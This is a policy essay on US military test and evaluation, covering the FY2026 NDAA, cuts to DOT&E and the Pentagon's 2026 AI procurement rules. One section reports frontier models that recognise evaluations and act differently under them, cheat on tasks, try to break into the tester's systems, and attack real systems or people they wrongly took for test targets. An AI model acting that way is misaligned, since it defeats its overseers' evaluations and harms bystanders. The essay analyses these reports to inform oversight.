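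The pathways described so far mostly reduce testing by changing the program around it, but Congress has also begun to change the testing process directly. In May 2024, a House subcommittee proposed that the Defense Innovation Unit pilot an "alternative testing and evaluation pathway" (DiNardo, 2024, *CITI mark-up assigns DIU to establish testing and evaluation pilot program*). The Senate included a version of this proposal in its draft defense act for fiscal 2026.

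Toh and Gledhill criticised that draft in October 2025. They said section 805 would have replaced test requirements fixed at the start of a program with a more flexible process that relied heavily on companies testing their own products. They also objected that it blurred the difference between developmental and operational testing.

Combining the two lets users find a confusing screen or a useless alert while engineers can still change it cheaply, and one flight can supply data for both purposes. Reusing the same trials as proof is dangerous, however. If a developer runs 300 trials, corrects the software after each failure and repeats them until all 300 succeed, the result shows only that the software can pass the cases its developer has been studying, so the buyer still needs to test it on new ones.

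House and Senate leaders negotiated a compromise version of the draft, which the President signed on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The enacted pathway is in section 218. Companies with software and fast-moving products have access to it but no guarantee of using it, as Field (2025) explains in *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA*.

The Senate draft had also proposed letting the Pentagon skip the prototype stage and go straight to production for some new technology. According to Field, expanded other transaction authority was among the ideas that negotiators dropped, although the act does allow these agreements for experimentation. A critic of the draft could reasonably be relieved that they dropped it, since a prototype stage gives testers at least one chance to find a fault before a large order.

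The scope of the new pathway changed during the negotiations. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary* tied it to programs on the software pathway. Section 218(f) of the final act refers to programs "relating to software and covered hardware", and the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* describes a pathway for new warfighting capabilities generally.

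Section 211 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the defense bill that the U.S. Senate's armed services committee reported in June 2026, would replace those words about software and hardware with a reference to programs under the software pathway. This would bring the text closer to the Senate's first version.

The proposed wording looks narrower for most physical products. A new drone airframe might qualify as covered hardware under the existing wording, while the proposed wording would cover the drone only through its software. But the software pathway also accepts software built into weapons, so targeting software could still qualify. A company that wanted the alternative tests would also have a reason to present its product as a software program. Since the Pentagon already favours the software pathway for software, the change might exclude few AI systems.

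Section 218 appears in the U.S. Code as a note under the law on operational testing, which still bars full production of ordinary major weapons before testing. Field expects the act's effects to depend on how the Pentagon carries it out. The effects of the testing provision will depend largely on whether testers outside the company can choose some of the trials and see the raw results.

### What delay costs

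More testing is not always safer, because troops keep using the old equipment while they wait. Suppose new equipment would save *s* lives a month, and further testing would take *m* months. Testing has a chance *q* of finding a serious fault that would otherwise cost *h* lives before somebody corrected it in the field. Waiting saves lives overall only if

*qh* > *ms*.

If the new equipment would save five lives a month, delaying it three months for testing would lose 15 lives. Tests with a 20% chance of finding a fault that would kill 30 people would save six lives on average, so the buyer should field the equipment now. If the equipment would save only one life every two months, the delay would lose 1.5 lives, and the buyer should wait for the tests. The decision therefore depends heavily on the estimate of *s*, the number of lives saved per month, which often comes from people who want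 the product fielded.

The best-known case for speed is the MRAP, a heavy armoured vehicle with a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast from a bomb underneath. Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 of them in February 2005, when roadside bombs were killing troops in Humvees, but the request stalled. In May 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the vehicle the Pentagon's top priority, and more than a thousand were in Iraq by the end of the year. The Pentagon eventually bought about 27,000 for more than $40 billion.

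The program used proven technology, gave contracts to nine companies, and kept the most important tests, putting sample vehicles through blast trials. Designs that failed did not get large orders. Testing, production and fielding then overlapped, and crews found other problems while using the vehicles. The vehicles were tall and heavy, and rollovers accounted for nearly 40 of 66 accidents in one period of 2007 and 2008. They also struggled on Afghanistan's rough roads, so the Pentagon bought a lighter version in 2009.

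The number of lives the MRAP saved is disputed. One Pentagon estimate from 2012 was as high as 40,000, which is hard to believe because it is about six times the number of American troops who had died in Iraq and Afghanistan by then. More credible evidence came from records of individual attacks, in which people in MRAPs were far more likely to survive a bomb than people in Humvees.

The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared deaths in Army units as their vehicles changed. They found that replacing lightly protected vehicles with armoured Humvees saved lives in infantry units at a reasonable cost. Replacing armoured Humvees with MRAPs, which cost about three times as much, did not clearly reduce deaths further. Defenders of the MRAP replied that such comparisons could miss its benefits, because the Army sent MRAPs to the most dangerous places and crews drove them on roads they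 would otherwise have avoided. Comparing attacks would also be flawed if insurgents used bigger bombs against MRAPs.

Both accounts are consistent with a strong case against the original delay. In 2005 many troops still lacked good armour of any kind, so *s* was probably high. By 2007 more of them had armoured Humvees, and the benefit of rushing an MRAP to a particular unit depended on what that unit was already driving. An official considering a new AI system should likewise compare it with the tools soldiers have now, including the previous version of the software.

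Early use also improves software in ways that a test range cannot. In 2016 and 2017, a small Air Force team worked with planners who were using a whiteboard to schedule aerial refuelling for operations in the Middle East. The team had a simple planning tool in use within about four months and kept changing it as the planners asked for more. The Air Force credited the tool with saving hundreds of thousands of pounds of fuel a week. Bad plans were easy to notice because experienced planners reviewed them before any tanker took off.

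If a fault appears once in every 1,000 uses, a test with 300 independent trials has only about a 26% chance of revealing it. Ten thousand uses in the field will almost certainly reveal it, but they will also produce about ten failures. Finding the fault this way is worthwhile if each failure wastes ten minutes of a planner's time, but not if the software mistakes a civilian truck for an armoured vehicle and nobody checks before a strike.

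Buyers can sometimes get the extra experience without accepting the failures by running new targeting software alongside the existing process for a few months, recording its recommendations while people continue to make decisions the old way. This works only if analysts take the time to compare the recommendations with what was actually there, and the trial cannot show how soldiers will behave once they start to trust the software.

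## The independent test office

On any pathway, someone has to judge whether the test results are good enough, and a program manager is badly placed to do it. Managers answer for cost and schedule, and a program can lose its funding over a bad result. They also tend to change jobs every few years, often before troops have used the equipment enough to find its faults. In 1983 Congress created DOT&E so that people with no stake in a program would oversee its operational testing. The Senate vote was 91 to 5. In a letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) traces the decision to scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun.

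### The Sergeant York

The Army wanted a radar-directed gun to protect its forward troops from helicopters and low-flying aircraft, and planned to buy 614 of them for about $4 billion. Two companies developed rival prototypes, and each could give up some requirements to lower its costs. The Army was in a hurry and combined developmental and operational testing into one short trial. Ford Aerospace won in 1981.

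The Army knew of faults in Ford's gun when it chose Ford as the winner. GAO told Congress in 1984 that a check test begun in November 1981 showed Ford had not corrected them as required. The Army also cancelled a seven-month reliability test because the prototypes were too deficient to undergo it. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) recommended settling the question before the Army exercised an option for two more years of production, but production continued.

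In 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered $54 million of tests of the DIVAD gun under battlefield conditions. Congress let the program continue but would release the money only if he certified that the gun met its contract specifications. DOT&E monitored the tests, and Time reported that its first director, Jack Krings, judged the gun "not operationally effective". Weinberger cancelled it in August 1985, after the Pentagon had paid $1.8 billion for 65 guns. The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985) reports that he called its advantages over existing weapons marginal and said cancelling it would save $3 billion.

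The Army had run its own operational test agency, separate from its program managers, since 1972, and much of the bad news about the gun came from Army tests. But the Army could keep buying the gun anyway. In 1985 an official outside the Army took the results to Defense Secretary Weinberger, and Congress had tied funding to those results. DOT&E's contribution is hard to judge, since Weinberger had ordered the tests himself.

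### What the office can approve, report and block

The director of DOT&E needs Senate confirmation and reports directly to the Secretary of Defense, so no service chief or acquisition official can edit the findings first. The director approves major programs' test plans, reports on those programs before full production, can demand test data from the services, and reports to Congress every year.

The director cannot stop a program. The closest thing to a veto is refusing to approve a test plan, which holds up the operational test and therefore full production. After the test, the Secretary can proceed despite an unfavourable report, so the office's influence depends on whether Congress acts on the report, as it did with the IVAS headset.

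In an August 2026 letter from Senator Warren's office to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, members of both armed services committees complained that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. The law they cite requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report, but it does not clearly require the reports to be posted online. Without them, outsiders will struggle to check whether a program corrected the faults that testers found the year before.

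By law, the office oversees programs above certain cost thresholds, plus any others that the director or the Secretary designates, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. For most AI software, designation is probably the main route to independent oversight. At her 2025 confirmation hearing, Amy Henninger, the nominee for director, declined to promise to honour congressional requests to oversee particular programs.

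### The 2025 cut

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, though the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hampered the delivery of weapons, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

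The complaint about duplication has some merit. The services have their own test teams, as Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* points out, and DOT&E's staff mostly review other people's plans and results. If the service testers do good work, a second set of reviewers adds cost for little benefit. The Sergeant York is a counterexample. A service that has spent years asking Congress for a weapon has a stake in the test results, even if its testers work outside the program office.

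The savings are harder to assess because Hegseth gave no breakdown. Salaries can explain only a small part of them. Even at $250,000 a post, cutting 96 civilian posts would save only $24 million, so most of the money presumably comes from contractors and the work they did. Weinberger expected to save $3 billion by cancelling the Sergeant York, which equals ten years of these savings, before inflation. Occasional cancellations of that size would be enough to justify the spending, though few tests lead to one.

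Critics in Congress say the Pentagon has never supplied analysis to justify the cut or the savings. In the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, and the fiscal 2027 budget was the first under that rule. According to the August letter, GAO's findings show that the Pentagon is not following the rule. The Pentagon also owed Congress a report on how the reorganization had affected testing. The report was due within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act, but the Pentagon had not submitted it by May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

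#### How many people the office lost

Published figures for the office's civilian staff before the cut range from 82 to 126. The highest is the number of authorized posts, which the August letter cites from GAO's June 2026 review. *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that 106 of those posts were filled. The lower figures come from a table in GAO's review and from a defense official who spoke to Defense News.

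| Source | Before the cut | After the cut | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Warren's office | 126 | 30 | Authorized civilian posts |
| Breaking Defense | 106 | Not given | Filled civilian posts |
| GAO table | 89 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 | Authorized civilian posts in the areas listed |
| Defense News | 82, plus 12 military | Not given | People on the staff |

The 37 posts missing from GAO's table may have belonged to parts of the office that no longer exist. Military Times reports that the reorganization abolished two directorates. One of them, for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, has no row in the table. The gap between 106 and 82 might reflect different dates, or staff on loan from the services, whom Hegseth ordered back in his memo.

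The size of the cut depends on the starting point. From 126 authorized posts to 30, the cut is 76%. From 94 people to the 45 civilians and military staff Hegseth allowed, it is 52%, which fits press reports that the office had lost more than half its staff.

#### The shorter oversight list

DOT&E had between 237 and 266 programs on its oversight list each year from fiscal 2021 to 2024. The number fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The staff cut does not explain the whole drop, because some programs had finished testing or merged, the Pentagon had cancelled others, and DOT&E decided that some no longer needed oversight.

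The timing suggests that the reorganization mattered. POGO compared the lists of 8 May and 31 July 2025 and found that the number of programs under operational-test oversight had fallen from 251 to 152. Programs finish or merge every year, but in earlier years new ones had roughly replaced them. New leadership removing stale entries could also cause a sudden drop, but not every entry removed was stale. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* notes that the office stopped overseeing operational testing of the Army's new rifle, an odd choice, since the M16 played a part in the office's creation.

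Although the list was shorter, each person had more to do. In fiscal 2024 the office had about 2.1 programs for every authorized civilian post. The ratio rose to 5.8 in June 2025 and was still 3.8 in January 2026, assuming the list stayed at 173 programs. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, including some in unfamiliar fields. For about two months they also had trouble getting test data because the contractor that stored it had stopped work. But GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

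The office has since rebuilt some areas faster than others. Cyber assessment, which matters for attacks on AI systems, had nine of its original ten posts by January 2026. Land warfare, which would probably cover the Army's drone software, had five of 19.

Oversight of the middle tier was also limited. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the oversight list, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to increase oversight of them. Staff worried that the services could use the middle-tier pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO asked whether Congress should require DOT&E to oversee such programs, and the Senate has proposed new duties for the office.

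Staff whose colleagues have just lost their jobs are not neutral witnesses, and GAO did not confirm any case of troops receiving a faulty system because of the cut. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because GAO is worried about "undocumented" shortfalls, and the office cannot document problems in a system it never examined. Weapons that received less scrutiny in 2025 also may not reach troops for years.

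### Whether testing causes delay

One argument for a smaller test office is that testing slows programs down. Suppose a program planned for eight years takes eleven because operational testers find a fault, engineers spend two and a half years correcting it, and a second test takes six months. The program office might blame testing for the whole delay, but the retest added only six months, and the rest went to correcting a fault that already existed. Without the first test, the program would have finished on time, but the troops would have received a system with the fault still in it.

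The evidence mostly supports this account. GAO's 2025 work attributes long schedules to optimistic plans. In 2011 DOT&E reviewed 67 programs with significant delays and found that 56 had performed poorly in tests, while only eight had been delayed by problems running the tests. DOT&E had an obvious interest in that finding, but congressional auditors reached a similar one in 2015. Of the 454 programs the office had overseen over five years, officials could name only 42 with significant disputes about operational testing, and those disputes had led to limited increases in cost and time.

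These reviews are old, and neither compared tested programs with similar ones that skipped testing. They also don't show that testing places no burden on programs. Programs wait for test ranges and aircraft, and their staff argue with testers over how many trials are enough.

Much of that delay arises because testers are brought in late. Adding a way to record why the software chose a target might take an engineer a week if a tester reads the draft contract, but it could take months after the design is fixed. In December 2025, GAO found that Pentagon policy for major programs and the middle tier largely omitted early involvement of testers, while policy for software and urgent programs did somewhat better. According to the August letter, the Pentagon had not addressed any of the 13 recommendations in that review.

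Cutting the office could even slow major programs, because the director still has the same legal duties towards them but now has fewer people to review their documents. The alternative test pathway may shorten the wait for some software programs, but most aircraft and ship programs will still have to wait.

### What makes AI hard to test

Testers can spend years preparing to test an aircraft because it changes slowly. If the Pentagon meets its 30-day goal for new commercial models, they could face two dozen versions in two years. Comparing each version with the last saves some work. Suppose the old and new versions of the Army's drone software give the same answer on whether an image contains an armoured vehicle for 9,800 of 10,000 stored images. Analysts need to check only the other 200 to learn which version makes fewer mistakes. If the new one is wrong on 120 of them and the old one on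 80, the new version's error rate is 0.4 percentage points higher. This method cannot reveal a fault that both versions share.

Even software with one job can face too many combinations of conditions to test fully. Suppose weather, terrain, time of day, camouflage and camera type each have four settings. That makes 1,024 combinations, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 in each would take about 306,000 trials without a failure. Testers can instead pick 16 combinations that include every pair of settings from different conditions exactly once. This gives them a chance to catch faults that depend on one or two conditions, such as snow at dusk, but they may miss a fault that depends on three.

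A general-purpose model that summarises intelligence, drafts orders and writes code is harder to test, because nobody can list all the relevant conditions. Grading is also difficult because two experienced officers may disagree about whether a plan is good, so a low score can reflect the grader as much as the model.

Random trials measure how often software fails by chance, but an enemy chooses what the software sees. If one camouflage pattern in a million fools it, random trials will almost certainly miss that pattern, while an enemy who finds it can paint it on every vehicle. Testers therefore often measure how much effort an attack takes. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long the institute's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes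 to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, but every system they tested was still vulnerable. Needing several hours might deter a casual attacker, but would hardly deter a foreign intelligence service.

The people using the software also change. Suppose it mistakes 2% of civilian trucks for armoured vehicles and an analyst catches nine in ten of these errors, so 0.2% of trucks are still misidentified. After months of mostly correct answers, the analyst stops looking closely and catches only half of the errors. Then 1% of trucks are misidentified, five times as many, even though the software hasn't changed.

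During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. A two-week test with alert operators is unlikely to expose this kind of reliance. Testers could do better by waiting until users have had a system for a few months, then planting errors among its results and counting how many the users catch.

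### Models that suspect a test

Under the same conditions, a gun fires the same way on a test range as in battle, but a frontier model may behave differently in the two settings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "evaluation awareness" for models that recognise a test and change their behaviour as a result.

Suspicion is now common in some tests. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work. The model may not have believed it was being tested, and the figure does not show that it behaved any differently. But if suspicion did make a model more careful, then at that rate only 40 of 1,000 runs without a failure would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. From those 40, a buyer could conclude only that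 failures occur less than about 7% of the time, rather than less than 0.3%.

Some evidence suggests that models do behave differently when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment with a task that tempted models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. The 34% may also understate cheating in real use, since the model could have suspected a test without being told.

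Developers have better tools for studying evaluation awareness, but they do not always publish what a buyer would need. Anthropic had a judge model score transcripts of its own audits using readings from inside Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice Mythos 5.2 made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction.

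A model that suspects it is being tested can also become less careful. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, a model took hostile action against real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the episode in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. A military model could make the same mistake in a real operation, especially since forces design their exercises to look real.

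Models also cheat in tests of ability, so a pass may not show that the model can do the job. In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

More realistic tests are the natural remedy, and AISI has built a tool that simulates real deployments. But realistic tests carry their own risks. The institute had given models internet access in its cyber tests because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the models used that access against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests.

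Another remedy is to examine the model's internal workings. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that governments and other outside evaluators need access to them because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. The Pentagon cannot get this access to a commercial model unless the vendor agrees.

A buyer could also rely less on tests and monitor the model in use. Developers typically have one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. So the Pentagon cannot safely rely on monitoring after fielding to replace the tests it skips beforehand, although testing and monitoring together are better than either alone.

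### The Pentagon's own AI evaluators

Several Pentagon offices share the work of evaluating AI. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which signed the frontier agreements, has developed open-source testing tools, at first mainly for software that recognises objects in images. Those early tools would suit the Army's drone software better than a chatbot.

The same office has also tried evaluating language models with large groups of users. In an exercise it announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three models on two tasks, summarising medical notes and answering medical questions. They reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. This is a good way to find faults that engineers would not think of, but it does not measure how often the models would fail in ordinary work, because the participants were looking for faults.

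DOT&E would be the natural office to judge whether such evaluations are adequate, but its AI manual excludes generative models, and the office has lost the directorate that handled emerging technologies.

In March 2026 the Pentagon asked for an AI evaluation system. Automated tools could rerun thousands of test cases whenever a vendor releases a new version, which a team of 45 could not do by hand. Someone in government would still have to write cases the vendor has never seen and decide what score each job requires.

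## The Pentagon's 2026 rules for buying AI

Two documents from 2026 partly determine how much time those evaluators get. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed an AI strategy that makes quick delivery of new models a main criterion for choosing vendors. In June, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to test it rigorously. Neither document sets a maximum failure rate for any use of AI. Officials still have to choose one, and the documents mostly affect how long they have to check that a system meets it and which checks they may skip.

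### The January strategy and its waiver board

In the strategy, the Department of War describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future. It sets up seven "pace-setting projects". One gives three million staff access to commercial models, and another builds AI agents that help plan campaigns and carry out strikes. Each project has a single leader and reports monthly to the Deputy Secretary and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

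Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers to" activities including data sharing, test and evaluation, contracting and hiring, along with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". This could mean removing obstacles that delay testing, such as a long wait for a test range, which would help testers. It could also mean cutting back testing itself, as one of the policies that inhibit fielding. The end of his sentence supports the second reading, as does his next step, creating a board that can waive requirements.

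The Under Secretary runs this Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement and escalate other problems for immediate resolution. For the Army's drone software, the board could waive the requirement that testers keep a dataset from the developer, or the rules that trigger new tests after fielding. It could not waive the testing duty in Title 10, which is statute, but that duty probably would not cover the drone software. Frontier models have even less protection for the board to remove, because DOT&E's AI manual already excludes them and the general rule on operational testing is Pentagon policy, which the board could waive.

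The Under Secretary also approves developmental test strategies for the Pentagon's top programs, so one official is responsible for both testing and speed. This could work well, since someone who understands testing can tell useful tests from redundant ones. But the strategy's metrics for the monthly reports are "deployment velocity" and operational cycle time, and it has no similar metric for failures. The strategy also doesn't require the board to publish its waivers or to schedule waived tests for later. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the board has removed duplicate paperwork or a necessary test.

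Some waivers would do little harm. Hegseth wants one network's security authorization to carry over quickly to others, which would reduce the repeat work that Courtney complained about. He also let the Chief Digital and AI Office direct the release of Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and offices that refuse its requests must justify the refusal within seven days. This could help testers who need footage of vehicles in snow as much as it helps developers.

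### What the 30-day criterion compresses

Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries so that the Pentagon can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. He made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases of models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes it as a requirement to adopt frontier models within 30 days, but the criterion covers only whether a vendor makes this possible, and officials may still hold a model back. A long delay would go against the strategy's purpose, however, because Hegseth also wrote that the Pentagon cannot work with models that are months old.

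The time limit starts at public release, when the vendor has already finished its pre-launch tests, so the criterion shortens only the government's own testing, the security authorization and any work to adapt the model to classified networks. According to Courtney, authorization alone usually takes three to six months, so it would have to become several times faster even if the government ran no other tests.

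Officials could gain time by testing models before release. If a vendor gave the Pentagon a nearly final version 60 days before release, officials would have 90 days to test it instead of 30. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests some models before release. The strategy neither requires nor rules out early access.

Without early access, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean trials in 30 days, or about 100 a day for one task. How hard that is depends on what counts as a trial. The daily rates below are invented but plausible:

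| Kind of trial | Trials a day | Trials in 30 days | Failure rate that a clean run rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored questions that a computer can mark | 10,000 | 300,000 | Above about 1 in 100,000 |
| Written answers that an analyst marks | 100 | 3,000 | Above about 1 in 1,000 |
| Field exercises with troops | 1 | 30 | Above about 1 in 10 |

If installation and paperwork take up half the month, the failure rates in the last column double. A single failure raises the daily number of trials needed for the 1-in-1,000 standard from about 100 to 157. A general-purpose model has many tasks, and testing 20 of them to that standard would take about 2,000 trials a day. If each answer took ten minutes to mark, the Pentagon would need about 60 full-time markers, more than the number of civilian posts DOT&E had in January.

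A month is therefore long enough to check a model that sorts documents, but far too short to learn how a headquarters performs when it relies on the model in an exercise. Officials could release a new model for office work within 30 days and keep the previous version for riskier jobs until testers finish checking the new one. This would arguably meet the criterion because the strategy does not define "deployed", although Hegseth wants rapid updates at every level of command.

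The criterion could also affect vendors' own testing, even though the clock starts only at release. Suppose one vendor delivers its standard model 20 days after release, while another takes 50 days because it repeats its safety tests on the version for classified networks. The first vendor does better on a primary criterion, and the buyer may never learn what the second vendor's extra tests found. A large AI developer can avoid this problem by preparing the military version before release. A smaller company that builds military tools on someone else's model may not get the new version until the day of release, so it has to fit its testing within the 30 days.

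The best argument for the criterion is that old models have faults too. Enemies have had longer to study them, and developers often fix known weaknesses in the next version. In peralice's small experiment, for instance, the newer Claude model cheated less than its predecessor. But a model that is better on average may not be better at a particular job, so a buyer needs to run some tests of its own before switching.

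Kane and Chaudhry think compressed evaluation could defeat its own purpose, because if nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators will learn to distrust it and stop using it. They cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those models are now well out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The benchmark is still a useful reminder that a model can be reliable at one task and poor at another that looks similar.

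They also report that in May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. If each vendor released three models a year, evaluators would face 24 releases a year, or about two in every 30-day window. Having more vendors makes it easier to drop a model that fails, but only if evaluators have time to detect the failure.

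### Usage, contests and "imperfect alignment"

The strategy also changes how projects keep their funding. The Chief Digital and AI Office must measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects their missions, and the Department of War will mainly use those measures to decide which systems get more money and which it retires. This is appealing because the Pentagon has bought plenty of software that its staff avoid, and usage is much easier to measure than the harm from unnoticed errors.

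Suppose one tool summarises intelligence reports in ten seconds and makes a serious error in 1 summary out of 50. A second tool takes a minute because it checks its sources, and makes such an error in 1 out of 500. Analysts notice only a tenth of the errors. An analyst who reads 20 summaries a day will notice one of the fast tool's errors about every 25 working days, which may seem tolerable, but will miss nine others in that time. Most analysts would probably choose the fast tool, and under a usage measure it would get the funding.

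The mission measure could correct for this if it included errors discovered later. If it included only hours saved or reports produced, it would also favour the fast tool. The strategy leaves that choice to the office that writes the measures.

Swarm Forge, one of the seven projects, applies competition to tactics. It pairs elite military units with technology companies to discover, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI. Fighting against AI should be especially useful for safety, because an opponent who wants to win will look for weaknesses that random trials miss. But operational testing is supposed to use typical users, and elite units may work around a fault that would defeat ordinary soldiers. As with the prize competitions, a good result would be a poor substitute for an acceptance test.

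The strategy required each of the seven projects to give its first demonstration to users within six months, by 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed this deadline and has made no statement about the projects' status. They had expected the demonstrations to show whether the strategy was producing systems the Pentagon could adopt at scale. The project leaders may have held back systems that were not ready, which would be evidence that the Pentagon was being cautious, but outsiders do not know why the demonstrations were late.

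The strategy's most criticised line is probably Hegseth's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. He might have meant agreement between offices, but in AI the word usually means that a model pursues the aims its developers and users intend. In that sense, the statement is probably right about some systems and wrong about others, because the harm from misalignment, like the number of lives lost to delay, varies between programs. A slightly misaligned model that drafts supply requests does little damage, while an agent that conceals a failed step from a commander during an attack could do a great deal.

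Ranking misalignment against other risks in advance is also unwise, because short tests measure it poorly, especially in models that recognise when they are being tested. An official who has been told that misalignment is a smaller risk than delay has little reason to spend part of a 30-day window looking for it.

### The June memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. It calls on agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available without delay. It also requires assurance, backed by rigorous testing, that all the AI agencies adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

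Two of its definitions are close to the idea of a safety margin. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Testers could apply both to the Army's drone software, but someone would still have to decide how many missed vehicles are too many and how much snow to allow for.

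The memorandum gives agencies 120 days to update their procurement processes so that they can quickly bring in the best models from several vendors. Kane and Chaudhry incorrectly write that it mandates deploying new models within a month. The 30-day figure comes from the January strategy, which binds the Pentagon but not, for example, the CIA.

Kane and Chaudhry's other complaint, that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and provides no funding for it, is partly right. The memorandum requires the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence to write the standard test methods. But it does not say who will run the tests or who can stop a deployment after a bad result, and it never mentions DOT&E. Its planned AI test range depends on Congress providing the money. The NSA's experience with codes and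 network security suits it to finding data poisoning or a stolen model. Testing whether soldiers make good decisions with an AI tool is closer to DOT&E's work.

The main duties that affect testing fell due on two dates:

| Duty | Who must do it | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons | The Pentagon | 3 September |
| Issue a policy for AI in national security systems | A committee on those systems and the White House budget office | 3 September |
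| Update procurement to bring in new models quickly | The Pentagon and intelligence agencies | 3 October |
| Submit standard test methods for White House review | The Pentagon, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October |
| Write a joint strategy for AI risk and assurance | The Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October |

These dates favour speed. Agencies had to finish their faster buying procedures on the same day that the test methods went to the White House for review, so they could begin using the procedures while the methods were still in draft. An earlier date for the methods would have let officials build them into the procedures from the start.

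It is unclear whether the test methods arrived on time. The White House asked for them at "appropriate classification levels" and will publish them only where appropriate, so officials could have met the deadline without the public knowing. Officials have good reason to hide test cases from vendors, but less reason to hide general methods, such as how many trials a high-risk use requires. Publishing the methods would let outsiders judge whether the testing is rigorous.

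The new policy for AI in national security systems may matter as much as the test methods. The memorandum cancelled the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had required agencies to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions, although their chief AI officers could waive the requirement. The new policy is supposed to be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, which also require testing of high-impact AI before use. If the drafters follow those rules closely, the new policy could keep much of the old testing requirement.

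Agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is meant to keep vendors from disabling these systems, but it could also help testers, because a vendor could not quietly replace the model they had examined. The approval step would be a good time to run new tests, but it could become a formality if officials have to approve updates from eight vendors at the pace the January strategy calls for.

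### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012. The latest update listed by the Congressional Research Service (2026) is from January 2023. Under that version, developers must test such weapons in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and senior officials must review most new types before development and again before fielding. If a weapon's behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, it must go through testing again.

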